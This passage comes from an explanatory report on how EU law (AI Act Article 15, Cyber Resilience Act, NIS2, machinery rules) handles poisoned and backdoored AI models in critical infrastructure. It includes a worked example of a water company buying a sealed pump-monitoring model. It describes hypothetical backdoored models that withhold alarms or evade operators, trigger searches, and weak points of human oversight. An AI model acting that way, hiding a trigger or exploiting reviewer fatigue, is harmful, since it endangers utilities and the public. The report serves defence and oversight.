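| NIS2 Directive | Operators of essential services such as energy and water | National laws due since October 2024 |

Only Article 15 of the AI Act deals with poisoning by name, requiring measures against poisoned training data and pre-trained components. This requirement was to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because standards and national authorities were not ready.

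Article 15 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". That phrase covers an intruder who alters a supplier's data, but it is a poor fit for a supplier who deliberately backdoors its own product. Other laws would still apply to that supplier.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain which systems the duty covers. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, lists three conditions, all required. The system must be a safety component. It must be used to run digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its operator must be officially designated as a critical entity. An identical system at an undesignated utility falls outside this category, as do models at refineries and chemical works, which are not among the listed uses.

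The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, shows how narrow the category is:

| Use of the model | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Sensing pressure in a water network | Yes |
| Predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes |
| Finding anomalies in a power grid to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Predicting maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No |
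| Forecasting electricity demand | No |
| Warning a grid control centre of a likely outage | No |

The Commission excludes the pipeline model because separate safety systems keep working if it fails, which is a good reason. Its argument that a false outage warning would not cause an outage is weaker, because a backdoored model would do harm by giving no warning when one was needed. The agencies' generator example has the same weakness. The Commission argues more convincingly that the warning is only one of several precautions.

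Older systems may never have to comply with Article 15. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a model before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling units of the same type afterwards without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reports that the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky called the exemption "a loophole" and warned that it encourages companies to sell risky systems early. Whether retraining counts as a significant design change matters for poisoning, because each round is another opportunity for poisoned data to enter, but the regulation's explanation of the exemption doesn't mention retraining.

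Suppliers who must comply will probably rely on a draft European standard, prEN 18282, which went out for comment in May 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, publication is planned for January 2027. The draft has separate clauses on data poisoning, model poisoning, and testing a system's resistance to poisoning. Suppliers may replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable if they justify the alternative in their documentation. This flexibility is sensible, since no search can find every backdoor, but it means that two suppliers could run very different tests and both comply. The standard will be voluntary, but if the EU cites it in its Official Journal, a product that follows it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

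The European Union removed machinery, including factory robots and production lines, from the direct scope of Article 15 of the AI Act and told the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, estimates that this saves a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicate first-year costs. Critics fear it will weaken protection. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* argues that workers can die if the AI that protects them fails. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* quotes a warning of "dangerous loopholes" from the European consumer organisation BEUC.

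Who is right depends on what the Commission writes. If it carries over the passage on poisoning, machine makers will have the same duty with less paperwork. Until then, the Machinery Regulation's own security rules will apply. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* stresses that the regulation still applies from January 2027. From that date, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. This general duty does not mention backdoors but could cover them.

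The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with or without AI. Makers must assess security risks, take care when using other companies' components, draw up a software bill of materials and fix vulnerabilities. A high-risk AI system that complies also counts as meeting the security requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, but only to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. If the declaration did not cover poisoned training data, the system would not count as meeting that part of Article 15.

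Operators have fewer duties specific to AI. NIS2 requires them to manage cybersecurity risks, including those from their suppliers, which gives a utility a legal reason to ask about a model's origin.

### Buying a sealed model for a pumping station

Suppose a water company with 40 pumps wants to predict bearing failures. A supplier offers a sealed unit that reads vibration, temperature and motor current, and gives each pump a health score once a day. The company will not receive the model's weights or training data. For an extra fee, the unit can also set the pumps' speeds.

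The company can ask who trained the model and on whose recordings, who labelled the failures, whether the model started from another organisation's weights, and how the supplier searched for backdoors. NVIDIA publishes some of this information for its open models, so the request is reasonable. If the pumps have independent protection, the maintenance model is probably not high-risk, and the supplier may have no legal duty to answer. The company can still put the questions in the contract. McCann FitzGerald notes that a designated critical entity can also use its procurement documents to require compliance with the high-risk rules, without telling the supplier about its designation.

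The company would be relying on the supplier's answers to check the supplier's own work. A stronger contract would let an outside laboratory examine the model's weights in confidence and tell the company the result without revealing the supplier's trade secrets.

CISA and its partners recommend testing a model first on equipment away from the working plant. The company can replay recordings of past failures and run pumps with worn bearings. If the model catches 54 of 60 failures, it works reasonably well on ordinary faults. The company can also test events that an intruder might use as a trigger, such as an unusual sequence of pump starts.

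A systematic search for triggers would be harder. DeBackdoor, which searches image classifiers for triggers using only queries, can need 320,000 queries for each label. Someone would have to adapt it to vibration data, and because the sealed unit produces only one score per pump per day, the search would be impossible in practice without a test mode. If the supplier provided a mode that accepted a day's readings every second, the search would take nearly four days for each label. The company should therefore ask for a test mode before it signs.

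**What to log.** The company should keep the raw readings, the scores and the model version, and compare them with what mechanics find when they open a pump. Suppose eight bearings fail each year and a sound model misses one failure in ten. The probability that it misses at least two in a year is

1 − 0.9⁸ − 8 × 0.1 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 19%

If an attacker hid one extra failure, it would therefore look like chance in the records. The logs would be more useful after a serious failure, when engineers could replay the readings to look for a trigger. CISA and its partners also advise training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors or their own senses. For example, a mechanic with a handheld vibration meter might find a bad bearing before it fails.

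The contract should let the company disable the model, its internet connection and its automatic updates without stopping the pumps. A switch on each pump can stop the pump when vibration exceeds a fixed limit, whatever score the model gives. The company should also decide when to install a new version, run the same tests on it and keep the old version as a fallback. Comparing the two versions' scores on archived readings can reveal a general change, but not a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the archive.

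Adding the function that sets pump speeds changes the risk, because the model's output would then alter the pressure in the pipes. The company could have an ordinary controller outside the unit limit the speed and how fast it changes, and take over if the pressure leaves a safe range. The company should also test the takeover, since a sudden change in pump speed can send a damaging pressure wave through the pipes.

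The legal position could change too. The European Union now defines a safety component to include any part whose failure endangers people or property, even if protecting them is not its purpose. Under the same regulation, however, systems intended only to automate or optimise a process have no safety function. A supplier might argue that the unit only saves electricity, but the company could reply that a wrong speed can burst a main.

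Even after all these precautions, the company would not know whether someone had poisoned the supplier's recordings, whether a base model had passed on a backdoor, or how the unit would respond to a trigger that nobody had tried. The vibration switches would still keep the pumps from running to destruction, but they would not give the early warning that the company had paid for.

### Advice or direct control

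CISA and its partners advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. If a backdoored model only recommends a pump speed, an operator can compare the recommendation with other readings and reject it. The attacker then has to deceive the operator as well as plant the backdoor.

Some companies have practical reasons for letting AI control equipment directly. Google first used AI to recommend cooling settings for its data centres, but operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. In 2018 it let the AI control the cooling directly and reported average energy savings of about 30%. The local control system checked each action against safety limits, and operators could take back control at any time. In 2023 the Japanese company ENEOS Materials adopted an AI controller from Yokogawa, an automation supplier, at a chemical plant. The controller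 operates valves that staff had adjusted by hand because conventional controllers could not manage the process. Yokogawa reported that the AI controller cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control.

The companies reporting these savings also own or sell the systems, but large savings are plausible for processes that people had been adjusting by hand. Smooth operation is weak evidence that a system has no dormant backdoor. The best safety argument for Google's design is that limits outside the AI constrain what it can do.

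Human oversight also protects less than it seems to. A model that recommends new settings every five minutes produces 288 recommendations a day, and an operator who has approved thousands of good ones may well approve a bad one. If a backdoor suppresses an alarm, the operator has nothing to review. A learned monitor that only gives advice could therefore be more dangerous than a learned controller if people rely on its alarms and no independent safety function covers the same hazard.

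For AI that updates control logic, the agencies suggest involving a person at particular points, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or differs from another sensor's. If five such cases arose a day, the operator would have time to examine each one properly.
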